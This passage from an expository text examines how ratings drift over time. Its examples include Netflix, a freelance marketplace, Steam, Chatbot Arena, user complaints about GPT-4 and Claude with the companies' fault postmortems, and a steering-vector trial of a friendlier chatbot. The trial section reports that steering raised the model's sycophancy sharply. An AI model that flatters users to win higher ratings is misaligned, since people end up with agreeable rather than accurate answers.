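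Wooden and Li say the ideal experiment would randomly assign some people to answer in every round and others only occasionally. They doubt that large national surveys can often afford it. A company with an app could run this experiment cheaply by prompting half of its new users every week and the other half every three months, then comparing their answers in a week when both groups get the question. It would also have to check whether more people in the weekly group had stopped answering.

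Asking less often reduces fatigue and makes the last answer harder to remember, but brief changes then disappear from the record.

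## Rising star ratings at Netflix and on an online labour market

Members of a national panel answer the same question on a fixed schedule, but people who give star ratings mostly choose what to rate and when. Their average can therefore change for more reasons. Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released over 100 million dated ratings for a competition in predicting how customers would rate films. The ratings came from about half a million customers and covered 17,770 films between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. In early 2004 the average rating suddenly rose from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. Films also got higher ratings the longer they had been in the data. Koren (2009) investigated both patterns in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, using his model of how ratings change over time.

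### A rating as a sum of three parts

Koren starts with a prediction that ignores the customer's taste in films:

predicted rating = μ + b_u(t) + b_i(t)

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_u(t) is how far user u tends to rate above or below that average at time t, and b_i(t) is how far above or below it film i tends to be rated at that time. In Koren's example, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 more, and Joe, a critical customer, gives 0.3 less, so the model predicts that Joe will give *Titanic* 3.7 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 3.9 stars. If Joe's term later falls to −0.8, his predicted rating for the film drops to 3.4.

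The film term has a fixed part and an adjustment for each period of about ten weeks. The user term, b_u(t), has a fixed part, a gradual drift and a separate adjustment for every day on which the person rated something. Koren also tries multiplying the film term by a factor c_u(t), because some people give a good film more extra stars than others do. In satisfaction-survey terms, a person's scale can shift through b_u(t) and stretch through c_u(t).

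He tested each version on ratings that the same customers gave later. The error below is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual stars:

| What the model allows to change | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9799 |
| Film terms | 0.9771 |
| Film terms, and user terms gradually | 0.9731 |
| The same, with user terms also varying by day | 0.9605 |
| The same, with a stretch factor for each user | 0.9555 |

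Adjusting for single days gives the largest gain, but this adjustment has little to do with slow drift. A customer's ratings on a given day tended to cluster around one value. Koren suggests that this could reflect the person's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or another member of the household using the account.

The full model adds the match between a customer's taste and a film's characteristics, and lets taste change over time too. Allowing for time reduced the error from 0.8911 to 0.8799. A version that allowed for time and used 10 dimensions of taste predicted better than a basic version that used 200 dimensions and ignored time.

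Better predictions don't show why a person's ratings changed. Joe's term could fall by half a star because he became a stricter grader or because he stopped enjoying films. The predictions also can't show whether the people or the films changed, because adding 0.2 to every user term and subtracting 0.2 from every film term leaves every prediction the same.

### What happened in early 2004

People who had been rating films since before 2003 raised their ratings sharply. For this reason, Koren rejected the explanation that the rise came from less demanding newcomers, although most customers in the data gave their first rating in 2004 or later.

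Netflix might also have become better at matching people with films. Its recommendations led to 60% of rentals, so better ones could have changed what people watched and rated. Or customers might have become more generous towards films in general. Koren imagines that Netflix changed the labels on its stars, so that five stars meant "loved it" instead of "superb movie". A customer could then give five stars to a silly comedy that she would never have called superb.

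To compare these two explanations, Koren divided the predicted ratings into the part due to taste and the rest. From early 2004 the taste part rose steadily, so people were increasingly rating films that suited them. The rest jumped once, by a smaller amount, at the same time. Both explanations seem partly right, but Koren had no record of a change in labels and could not say what caused the jump.

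The division may be imperfect. If people began to spread their ratings more widely and mostly rated films they liked, the taste part could rise even if the films suited them no better than before.

Koren found a clearer explanation for the higher ratings of older films, which were no better than new ones but had viewers whose tastes they suited more. The taste part of the ratings rose steadily with a film's age, whereas the rest rose only between about 1,000 and 1,500 days, probably because of the jump in 2004. Among films more than 1,500 days old, whose ratings all came after the jump, only the taste part kept rising. People may watch a new film because everyone is talking about it, but choose an old one more carefully.

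### Four ways to gain half a star

Suppose that a website for hiring freelancers has an average rating of 3.7 stars one year and 4.2 the next, although every kind of job is done exactly as well as before. With invented numbers, any of these changes could produce the rise:

| Source of the rise | What happens |
|---|---|
| Different raters | Strict customers give 3.4 on average and lenient ones 4.4. The lenient share of ratings grows from 30% to 80%. |
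| Different items | Software jobs get 3.4 on average and logo designs 4.4. The share of logo designs grows from 30% to 80%. |
| A changed interface | The website starts asking everyone for a rating. People who would have stayed silent give 4.7 on average and now provide half the ratings. |
| A changed sense of what a star means | For half of all jobs, customers give one star more than they would have given the year before. |

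People's reporting functions change only in the last row. The website could detect the first two changes by following the same customers and comparing the same kinds of job, and the third by looking for a jump in ratings on the day it changed the interface. It would need other evidence of how satisfied customers are to detect the fourth.

The sources overlap in practice because a new interface can bring in different raters or change what a star means, as Koren guessed happened with the labels.

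An influx of casual users could raise a website's average rating even if nobody became more lenient. On MovieLens, a film-rating website, more active users give lower ratings on average, with a rank correlation of −0.37, according to *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026). The correlation was much weaker for CDs, at −0.07. Average ratings don't rise everywhere, though. *Latent Geometry of Taste* (2026) describes 32 million MovieLens ratings whose average stayed roughly stable over the years.

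### Good ratings for disappointing work

The clearest evidence of growing leniency comes from a large online labour market where employers hire people for remote tasks such as programming and data entry. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) found that employers' average rating of workers rose from 3.74 stars at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%.

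Changes in who was hiring or what they were hiring for don't seem to explain the rise in ratings. Ratings rose similarly among first-time and experienced employers, for cheap and expensive jobs, and within each of the two most common kinds of task. They also rose when an employer hired a worker for the first time, so the rise didn't come only from employers rehiring people they liked.

Ratings could still have risen because workers became better at their jobs. To check this, Filippas and colleagues examined a period when the website also asked employers for a private rating that neither workers nor other employers would see. About 15% of employers said privately that they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, but fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28% still gave at least four stars publicly. From June 2014 to February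 2015, private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly.

Nine months can't explain a decade, so they also used employers' written reviews. They trained a statistical model to predict the stars from the text of early reviews, then applied it to later ones. Between the first and last quarters of the data, the actual average rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the text predicted a rise to only 4.25. The unexplained part is

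(4.86 − 4.25) / (4.86 − 3.96) ≈ 68%

of the increase. When they trained the model on reviews from a later period, the figure was 57%. In *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), an earlier version of the study, they attributed at least 35–45% to lower standards. The exact share is evidently uncertain, but all three estimates leave a substantial part of the rise unexplained by better work.

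This calculation assumes that the meaning of words changes less than the meaning of stars. Filippas and colleagues argue that any inflation in the text makes their estimate too low, because employers who write "great" where they once wrote "good" make the work seem better than it was. That is true of praise, but if employers also came to write "terrible" about smaller failings, the text would make the work seem worse than it was, and the estimate could be too high. Reviews that called the work "terrible" averaged 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Employers may have started giving more stars for the same quality of work, or calling less serious failings "terrible". The average rating also rose for reviews containing common phrases of praise, such as "good job", which looser praise alone would not explain.

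### Why employers became more lenient

A low rating can cost a freelancer work, and the employer may feel some of that cost. The worker might complain or refuse to cooperate, or the employer might feel guilty. In the model by Filippas and colleagues, an employer who has received bad work gives a good rating anyway if

b ≤ c × Δw

Here b is the benefit she gets from telling the truth, Δw is the pay a worker loses from a bad rating, and c is the share of that loss she feels herself.

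This explains why ratings are too high, but not why they keep rising. Filippas and colleagues argue that a given rating harms a worker more as average ratings rise. Four stars was above average in early 2007 but far below average by 2016, so an employer who wanted to say "good, but not perfect" without harming the worker had to give more than four stars, which raised the average a little further.

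Their mathematical model doesn't capture this step, because it has only two ratings, good and bad. In the model, the penalty for a bad rating shrinks as more employers lie, because future employers learn less from a good one. Suppose half the workers do good work 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. If every employer is truthful, a worker's expected output, and so her pay, is 0.68 after a good rating and 0.32 after a bad one. If every employer gives good ratings regardless of the work, expected output after a good rating is only 0.50, and the penalty falls from 0.36 to 0.18. The model therefore explains why inflation slows down better than it explains why a four-star rating came to be seen as an insult.

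The website unintentionally tested how the consequences of ratings affect them when it announced in March 2015 that it would use private ratings to calculate a score for each worker's public profile. It updated the score only after five new ratings, so that workers couldn't tell who had given each one. The private ratings immediately began to rise relative to what the written reviews predicted. The increase was small, between 0.13 and 0.17 points on a ten-point scale in the simpler estimates, but the gap kept widening.

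Fear of retaliation is an unlikely explanation, since workers could rarely tell which employer had rated them poorly. Employers may not have wanted to harm anyone's prospects. Filippas and colleagues add that workers may have started telling employers how much the private ratings now mattered.

This leniency differs from the renorming in satisfaction surveys, although both change the reporting function. A nurse whose standard for a good life has risen may sincerely believe that 7 is the right number. But an employer who publicly gives a worker five stars and privately says she would never hire the worker again knows that the stars don't describe her satisfaction.

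### The opposite error from national surveys

If Prati and Senik are right about the United States, Americans' scale shifted up or stretched as their lives improved, so their scores stayed nearly flat even though their satisfaction rose. On the labour market, the scale seems to have shifted down. If an employer's latent satisfaction stays at 4 while the bottom of her scale falls from 0 to −0.5, her rating rises from 4 to 4.5, and the website appears to have improved when it hasn't.

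An analyst who had learned from national surveys to suspect hidden gains would therefore increase the error if she adjusted the rising ratings upward. She needs to know which way people's standards are likely to move before she corrects for them. Filippas and colleagues expect more inflation where people rate each other than where they rate films or products, because a strict rating might harm a freelancer, while a strict survey answer harms nobody. They found rising averages in four other marketplaces where people deal with each other, including one for short-term home rentals.

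Ratings of chatbots seem to behave more like national surveys. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and can vote that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. It also rose in comparisons of votes from the same internet address. Across all votes, however, the share barely changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%, although the average model by the end would beat an average model from the start about 78% of the time.

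### What happens when a website asks

In *Ask More, Hear Less*, the same three researchers, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), studied a change to Steam, a shop for computer games where players can recommend a game or not. In October 2019 Steam began asking players for a review, apparently once they had played for three hours. The researchers compared reviews written just before and just after the three-hour mark, using 21.6 million reviews of 315 games. After the change, there were about four times as many reviews just after the mark as just before it, and the difference in the share of positive reviews between the two groups grew by 6.6 percentage points. They estimate that 96% of the extra reviews were positive, compared with 86% of those written just before the mark.

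The score could have risen without any change in players' standards. The higher score may reflect the average player's opinion better, since satisfied players often say nothing unless someone asks. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the rise that the games had improved. Other studies cited by Chen and colleagues found that ratings shops requested by email were up to half a star higher than unprompted ones, and that hotels gained 0.15 stars after joining a scheme for requesting reviews.

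The extra reviews also made bad months harder to notice. Chen and colleagues applied their version of Steam's rating labels to reviews written just after three hours of play. Before the change, the labels registered 42% of the months in which a game's early reviews turned sharply worse. Afterwards, they registered 12%. The greater number of reviews largely made up for how little each one reflected changes in the game, so the reviews together still contained much of the information. But a label with fixed boundaries rarely changes when nearly all reviews are positive.

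Ratings often cluster at the top of the scale. In *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026), a study of drivers' ratings, the two highest labels, "Extraordinaire" and "Parfait", made up about 93% of all ratings. When almost everyone gets the top score, people can become more lenient without raising the average, so a flat average is not good evidence that their standards are stable. Written reviews may still reveal differences. *Review Text as a Leading Indicator of Displayed Reputation* (2025) found that warmer reviews of short-term rentals predicted a higher displayed rating over the following year, but only by about a hundredth of a star for each standard deviation of warmth.

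### What a correction for time removes

A company could try to correct for drift by subtracting each month's average from that month's ratings. Suppose freelancers' work improves by 0.2 stars while employers' growing leniency adds 0.3. The average rises by 0.5, and the correction removes all of it, including the improvement. A worker who stays 0.1 stars above average will seem not to have improved, although her work is 0.2 stars better.

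Koren's user terms can remove real changes in the same way. If Netflix replaced its scratched discs and everyone enjoyed every film more, the user terms could absorb the higher ratings as a change in how people rate. If Joe enjoyed the films Netflix sent him less because of habituation, his user term would fall and absorb that change too. This does no harm when Netflix only wants to choose his next film, because the user term adds the same amount to every film's predicted rating. But an optimizer meant to track whether Joe is becoming more satisfied would miss these changes if it subtracted his user term.

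To correct ratings for drift without removing real changes, a company needs something that has stayed the same. Economists measure price inflation by pricing the same basket of goods each year, but Filippas and colleagues point out that a labour market has no standard job comparable to a loaf of bread. Chatbot Arena does have fixed items, because some of its models don't change. When Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from other unchanged models and subtracted it, the average rise in "both are bad" votes for a model fell from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. Because the estimate uses only unchanged models, subtracting it would not hide a real improvement in a new model. Like anchoring vignettes, though, this correction can't show whether people grade old answers more strictly or have become less satisfied with them.

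Some recommender research makes no such correction and treats every change in ratings as a change in satisfaction. *MEMOIR* (2026), which proposes a system for following users' changing tastes, measures "rating drift" as the variation in a person's average rating between periods and interprets it as fluctuating satisfaction. If Joe's average fell by half a star, *MEMOIR* would count this as a change in his satisfaction, while Koren's model would count it as a change in his user term.

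## Complaints that ChatGPT and Claude have got worse

The Chatbot Arena visitors who became harder to please were judging models that had not changed. People who use ChatGPT or Claude every day rarely know whether their chatbot has changed, because the company can alter the model, its instructions or the computers that run it without telling anyone. Since 2023, users have repeatedly complained that ChatGPT or Claude has got worse. They were right in several cases, but in others their expectations may have risen while the chatbot stayed as good as before.

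Researchers can check these complaints, unlike the nurse's view of her new job, by measuring c, the circumstances, without asking for anybody's opinion. They save a set of questions, put them to the chatbot again months later and count the right answers.

### Two versions of GPT-4

In mid-2023 many enthusiasts were convinced that GPT-4, then the best model behind ChatGPT, had got worse since its release in March. OpenAI, its maker, denied having degraded it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, using unchanged copies that OpenAI had kept of both.

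Most of the attention went to one test, in which the researchers asked GPT-4 whether numbers such as 17,077 were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that the March version classified 97.6% of 500 numbers correctly and the June version 2.4%.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor found that this test was flawed because all 500 numbers were prime. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version called almost every one prime and the June version called almost every one composite. If a model's usual guess changes from "prime" to "composite", its score on a test of only primes will drop from nearly perfect to nearly zero, even if it is no worse at telling the two apart.

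In a revised version of their paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composites. On the enlarged set, accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the later one. The March version evidently made better use of easy clues, but its 84% is weak evidence that it could test for primes, because many composites are easy to spot. The new ones came from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those composite and every other number prime would score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had ruled out this shortcut by leaving out numbers with a factor below 30.

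The other tasks gave mixed results:

| GPT-4's results | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Medical exam questions, correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions that require several Wikipedia searches, correct | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Opinion survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programs that worked exactly as given | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that worked once the researchers removed extra text | 52% | 70% |

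The last two rows illustrate Narayanan and Kapoor's wider objection that people had mistaken changed behaviour for lost ability. A model gets most of its abilities from a long and expensive first round of training, which companies rarely repeat. They often adjust its behaviour afterwards with cheaper training. The June version wrote better programs but put formatting marks around them, so the success rate would have collapsed for a programmer who fed its answers straight into other software and improved for someone who copied the code out by hand.

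This objection counters the claim that GPT-4 had become less able, but it doesn't show that users were wrong to complain. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that people put a lot of effort into finding prompts that work, and that when those prompts stop working, it is little comfort to hear that the model still has the ability. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, OpenAI also conceded that performance on some tasks might have got worse, although most of its measures had improved.

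### How much a chatbot varies on its own

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question on the same day, so a difference between its March and June versions means little until we know how much each version's answers vary. Chen and colleagues measured this variation for GPT-3.5, an older model, by running their opinion survey twice on each version. The two runs gave different answers on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of the opinions changed, so chance explains only a small part of the difference.

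Such checks are less common than they should be. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies of this kind and finds that none reports the smallest change it could have detected. In one of them, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Both tests used the same model name, but OpenAI can attach that name to an updated model, so using the same name does not guarantee testing the same version.

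Repeated tests also show that performance can rise and then fall. In *ChatLog* (2023), ChatGPT's score for recognizing emotions in text rose from 24.9% in June to 28.9% in July and was back at 25.1% in September. By September, someone who had started using it for this task in July could correctly have said that it had got worse, while someone who had started in June would have noticed almost no difference from when they began.

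### Three faults in Claude's answers

In early August 2025, users began to report worse answers from Claude, the chatbot made by the company Anthropic. They were right. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in time and affected several Claude models (Sonnet, Opus and Haiku):

| What went wrong | When | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Some short conversations went to servers set up for very long ones | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
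| A wrong server setting put stray Thai or Chinese characters and obvious programming errors into answers | 25 August to 2 September | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| New code for choosing the next word set off an older software fault, which sometimes excluded the likeliest word | Late August to 4 September, or 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

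Anthropic gives percentages only for the first fault. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming assistant, during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. Others had no trouble, so users' reports contradicted each other.

An average rating would have been nearly useless for detecting this fault. If people give a normal answer 4.5 stars and an answer from a wrong server 3 stars, the average falls by about 0.01 stars when 0.8% of requests are affected, and by only 0.24 in the worst hour. An optimizer that tracks the average could easily miss the first three weeks of the fault, even though some users were getting bad answers repeatedly.

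Anthropic's own tests missed the faults too, partly because Claude often reaches the right answer despite a single mistake. The company says it relied too heavily on tests with noisy results. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault had different symptoms on different systems. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more conversations to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but nobody at first connected them with the change.

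Anthropic denies that it ever lowers quality to cope with high demand. Outsiders can't verify this, but Anthropic's account of the faults is easier to believe because it embarrasses the company. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use.

### When the model stays the same but the product changes

A second wave of complaints followed in early 2026, this time mostly about Claude Code. VentureBeat (2026) describes the most detailed one, by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD. She analysed 6,852 of her session files and concluded that since February Claude had been reasoning less, giving up sooner and editing code before reading enough of it. The head of Claude Code disputed her main conclusion and said that one change she cited only hid the reasoning from view. He also said that Anthropic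 had lowered the default amount of reasoning in early March.

On 16 April 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* mentioned another theory, that people were getting used to something that had once felt magical. A week later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product.

On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses made the program look frozen. In its tests, medium was only slightly worse and much faster, but users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a feature meant to delete old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after an hour away. A fault made the program delete reasoning at every later step too, so Claude kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. Anthropic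 fixed this on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. One test later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

At first, the company's tests had again failed to reproduce the problems. Two unrelated experiments had hidden the memory fault from its staff, many of whom were using a different version of the program from the public's.

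In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison was sceptical that GPT-4 had got worse. He thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were seeing more of its flaws (*Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*). In 2026, he accepted that complaints about Claude Code had real causes, although the causes were not in the models themselves (Willison, 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

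Anthropic's explanation may not cover everything, because Laurenzo dated the decline from February, before the first of the three changes. On 9 February, Anthropic had introduced a different way of deciding how long Claude reasons. That might explain the earlier part of the decline, but so might the change in how much reasoning users could see.

The case also shows a limit of frozen-version tests. According to Anthropic, programmers who sent requests directly to the model were not affected. A researcher who sent it a set of saved questions in the same way would have found nothing wrong and might have concluded that users were imagining the decline. Checking a complaint about a product requires testing the product people use, including its default settings and the software around the model.

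*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the model the same and tested 35 successive releases of the software around it, Qwen Code, on 50 programming tasks. Later releases did not solve significantly more tasks, yet they used nearly twice as many tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. The project's automatic checks caught none of the drops in quality that the researchers documented. With only 50 tasks, a small improvement between two releases would be hard to detect, but a large, steady one over 35 releases should have been visible.

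Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a tracker that runs a fixed set of programming tasks every day on the latest public release of Claude Code. These runs could detect a fault in the product that a test of the model alone would miss, but they couldn't show on their own whether the model or the software caused it.

### Investigations that find little

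OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming assistant, in October 2025. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team found several small faults but no single large one that could explain a steady decline. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a fault that made Codex switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

The team also found that people were using Codex differently. More sessions were long enough that Codex had to summarize the conversation and continue from the summary, and its accuracy fell each time it did this. Users had also connected more outside tools to it. Codex could therefore seem to get worse even if OpenAI had changed nothing.

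But OpenAI's investigation missed a fault that, according to Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, had been in Codex since 1 October 2025. In some users' setups, Codex ran commands without the settings they would have had if the users had typed them, and it fell back on other settings without an error message. Fitch reported the cause in January 2026, more than two months after OpenAI had published its findings. This is one developer's account of his own discovery, but it is a good reason not to treat an investigation that finds little as proof that users were mistaken.

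When users complained earlier about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic said it had found no widespread problem and had not changed the model or the system that ran it. According to The Decoder, some users who had made similar complaints in April 2024 later reported that Claude was back to normal. If nothing had changed then either, only the users' impressions had worsened and recovered.

### When expectations rise faster than performance

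Expectation-disconfirmation theory, from marketing research, offers one explanation of how a better product can leave people less satisfied. In 1980 Richard Oliver proposed that satisfaction depends on what customers expect and on how far the product exceeds or falls short of it, a gap he called disconfirmation. He tested the theory by surveying people about flu vaccination in two stages.

Suppose a chatbot's performance rises from 6 to 7 out of 10 over six months. In the same period a user reads about impressive new models and sees what her colleagues do with theirs, and her expectation rises from 5 to 7:

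| | Performance | Expectation | Performance minus expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| July | 7 | 7 | 0 |

If her satisfaction depends only on the gap between the chatbot's quality and her expectation, it falls by a point even though the chatbot has improved by a point. This is Easterlin's simple model, with her expectation as the standard.

Oliver's theory is less simple, because expectations also have an effect of their own. People who expect a good answer may read it more generously. With P for performance and E for expectation, we can write

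satisfaction = αE + β(P − E)

where α is the direct effect of expectation and β is the effect of the gap. Let β be 1. If α is 0, satisfaction falls from 1 to 0, as in the table. If α is 0.5, it is 3.5 in both months, because the benefit of expecting more exactly cancels the loss from a smaller gap. If α is 1, expectation drops out and satisfaction rises from 6 to 7 along with performance. The theory therefore doesn't predict that higher expectations always make people less satisfied. That depends on how the two effects compare.

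It also doesn't explain why a disappointed user would say that the chatbot has got worse rather than that it isn't as good as she hoped. Memory may explain this. In the British panel, people who gave the same low satisfaction score two years running mostly said that they had become less satisfied. A user who is disappointed today may similarly assume that she used to get better answers. If the company has saved old answers, it can show them to her beside new ones, and in this example she should prefer the new ones.

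Axios treats rising expectations as part of habituation, but one can occur without the other. A user could enjoy a chatbot's cheerful tone less each week even if her expectations stayed the same.

If a user's expectations rise and her ratings fall, testing the chatbot can't show whether the cause is hedonic adaptation or scale renorming, because in both cases its answers are as good as before.

### Telling the explanations apart

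Testing can still narrow down the causes of a perceived decline:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would single it out |
|---|---|
| The model changed | It does worse on fixed questions than a frozen copy of the old version, by more than the copy's results vary from run to run |
| The software around the model changed | Fixed tasks go worse in the public product but not when researchers send them straight to the model |
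| Users set harder tasks | The old version also fails at the new tasks, and the new version still succeeds at the old ones |
| Users noticed old faults | The faults are just as common in answers saved from the time when users were content |
| Users had a run of bad luck | The same requests, repeated many times, succeed as often as they used to |
| Users were influenced by others' complaints | Complaints rise after a widely shared post, even among people whose service had not changed |

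The test for harder tasks needs an old version to compare with, and companies don't keep old versions forever; in 2023 OpenAI maintained its frozen copies for only a few months. A company can test for old faults more easily, since it only has to keep a sample of answers. For example, it could compare how often Claude invented a source in January and in July. If the rate is the same but complaints about invented sources have doubled, people have probably become better at noticing them or more bothered by them.

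Bad luck is a plausible explanation for these complaints because so many people use these products. If a user gives a chatbot ten tasks a day and it succeeds at 80% of them on average, it will fail at five or more on about 3% of days purely by chance. Among a million such users, about 33,000 a day would have good reason to think that something had broken.

Luck can also make a chatbot seem to get worse. People who happen to get excellent answers in their first week are more likely to keep using it, but their luck in the second week will, on average, be ordinary. They will then find the chatbot worse even if it hasn't changed. People who started with bad luck may have left before they could notice an improvement.

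In April 2026, many people shared a result from a benchmark called BridgeBench as proof that Anthropic had weakened Claude Opus 4.6, but it was poor evidence of a decline. The model's accuracy appeared to have fallen by 15 percentage points, but the software researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first run had used six tasks and the second 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score had fallen by only about two points, mostly because of a single result. Claude Code did have faults that month, however.

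Detecting a small decline takes far more than 30 tasks. If a chatbot succeeds about half the time, a tester needs roughly 4,400 independent attempts with each version for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of three percentage points. This helps explain how a company's tests can miss a change that annoys thousands of people who use the product all day.

Other people's complaints are the hardest influence to isolate. In July, the technology journalist Grush (2026) wrote in *I used to love Claude* that the latest Claude models often misread his intentions and that people on Reddit had the same trouble. Their posts may have confirmed what he had already noticed, or made him see ordinary misunderstandings as part of a decline. A surge of complaints after a popular post may still reflect real faults. Laurenzo's analysis of Claude Code spread widely in April, and Anthropic confirmed the three faults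 less than two weeks later.

Anthropic could have used the faults of August 2025 to measure this influence. It could identify from its records which Claude Code users had messages sent to a wrong server; roughly 70% had none. If complaints also rose among the users in that 70% who were unaffected by the other two faults, something other than bad answers was making people complain.

To find out whether expectations are responsible, researchers would have to give the same people a frozen chatbot for several months, asking them before a task how well they expect it to do and afterwards how satisfied they are. Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested models, not users, and Anthropic and OpenAI looked for faults in their own systems. The Chatbot Arena study could follow votes from the same internet address but had no record of what the voters expected. A four-week trial that measured habituation to a friendlier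 chatbot comes closer to the study needed.

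## A four-week trial of how ratings of a friendlier chatbot change

When a chatbot starts to seem dull, either the company has changed it or the user has changed. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ruled out changes to the chatbot by keeping it fixed while the same people rated it for a month. They were studying the effects of talking every day to a chatbot that behaves like a friend.

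### One model, five levels of friendliness

Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model whose internal workings anyone can modify. Such a model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers to produce each word. The researchers trained another list of numbers, called a steering vector, on thousands of pairs of replies. One reply in each pair was relationship-seeking, which could mean that it contained jokes, expressed emotion, mentioned the chatbot's own experiences or showed a personal interest in the user. The other was formal and impersonal. Adding the vector at one of the middle layers makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. The researchers created five versions of the model by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 before adding it.

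The researchers steered the model rather than instructing it to be warm because users can get a model to stop following its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, the friendliness of steered models changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about 4 points for models that relied on written instructions.

Most of the model's abilities stayed within 2% to 5% of normal at the doses used in the trial. But its tendency to tell people what they wanted to hear rose from 37% to 89% between doses of −1.5 and 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial's. People with a friendlier version therefore probably got more flattery too, and could have tired of it.

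The trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the last session. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomly assigned which version each person got, whether they discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session of 30 to 40 minutes and answered a survey about a month later. People were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, so comparisons between a month of use and a single session are less reliable than comparisons between versions.

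### The shrinking lead

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on three scales: boring to engaging, dislike to like, and unhelpful to helpful. After the first session, the relationship-seeking versions (those with a positive dose) led the relationship-avoiding ones (those with a negative dose) by 11 points on engagingness. By the twentieth session, the lead was 4 points. The relationship-seeking versions' ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, or 3.2 points over the month, while the relationship-avoiding versions' ratings rose by 0.19 points a session, or 3.6 points over the month, so the rise narrowed the gap slightly more than the fall did.

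A lead in engagingness that falls steadily from 11 points to 4 should average about 7.5, but Kirk and colleagues report an average lead of 5.4 points for engagingness and 7.4 for likeability. They may have swapped the two labels, though the trend would be the same either way.

Companies typically train chatbots on the preferences people express in single interactions, when friendliness has its largest advantage. Suppose a developer can either make a chatbot friendlier or improve it in some other way that adds a steady 7 points. She would choose friendliness if she relied on first-session ratings, where it adds 11 points, but the other improvement if she relied on ratings after a month, when friendliness adds only 4. The friendly versions were still ahead at the end of the trial, so first-session ratings exaggerated the size of their advantage but got its direction right. If both trends continued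 in a straight line, the two groups' ratings would be equal after about 12 more sessions, though habituation may slow before then.

People found the chatbot most appealing at a friendliness dose of 0.5 and liked it less at the full dose. Kirk and colleagues also scored the friendliness of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was about as friendly as their own would be at a dose of 0.27. They suggest that training on brief interactions may explain why models have become friendlier, but the trial did not test this.

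Personal topics at first made the chatbot 2.7 points more engaging than policy debates did, but this advantage also shrank, by 0.22 points a session. Participants chose from a menu of 25 topics and may have started with the ones that mattered most to them.

The friendly and cool versions differed in helpfulness by only 0.2 points on average, which could easily be due to chance, and the gap stayed stable over the month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people had got used to the chatbot's charm but had not changed their view of its usefulness. The results for personal topics complicate this conclusion, because helpfulness ratings there fell by 0.28 points a session relative to policy debates, faster than engagingness ratings did.

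### Wanting more of what one likes less

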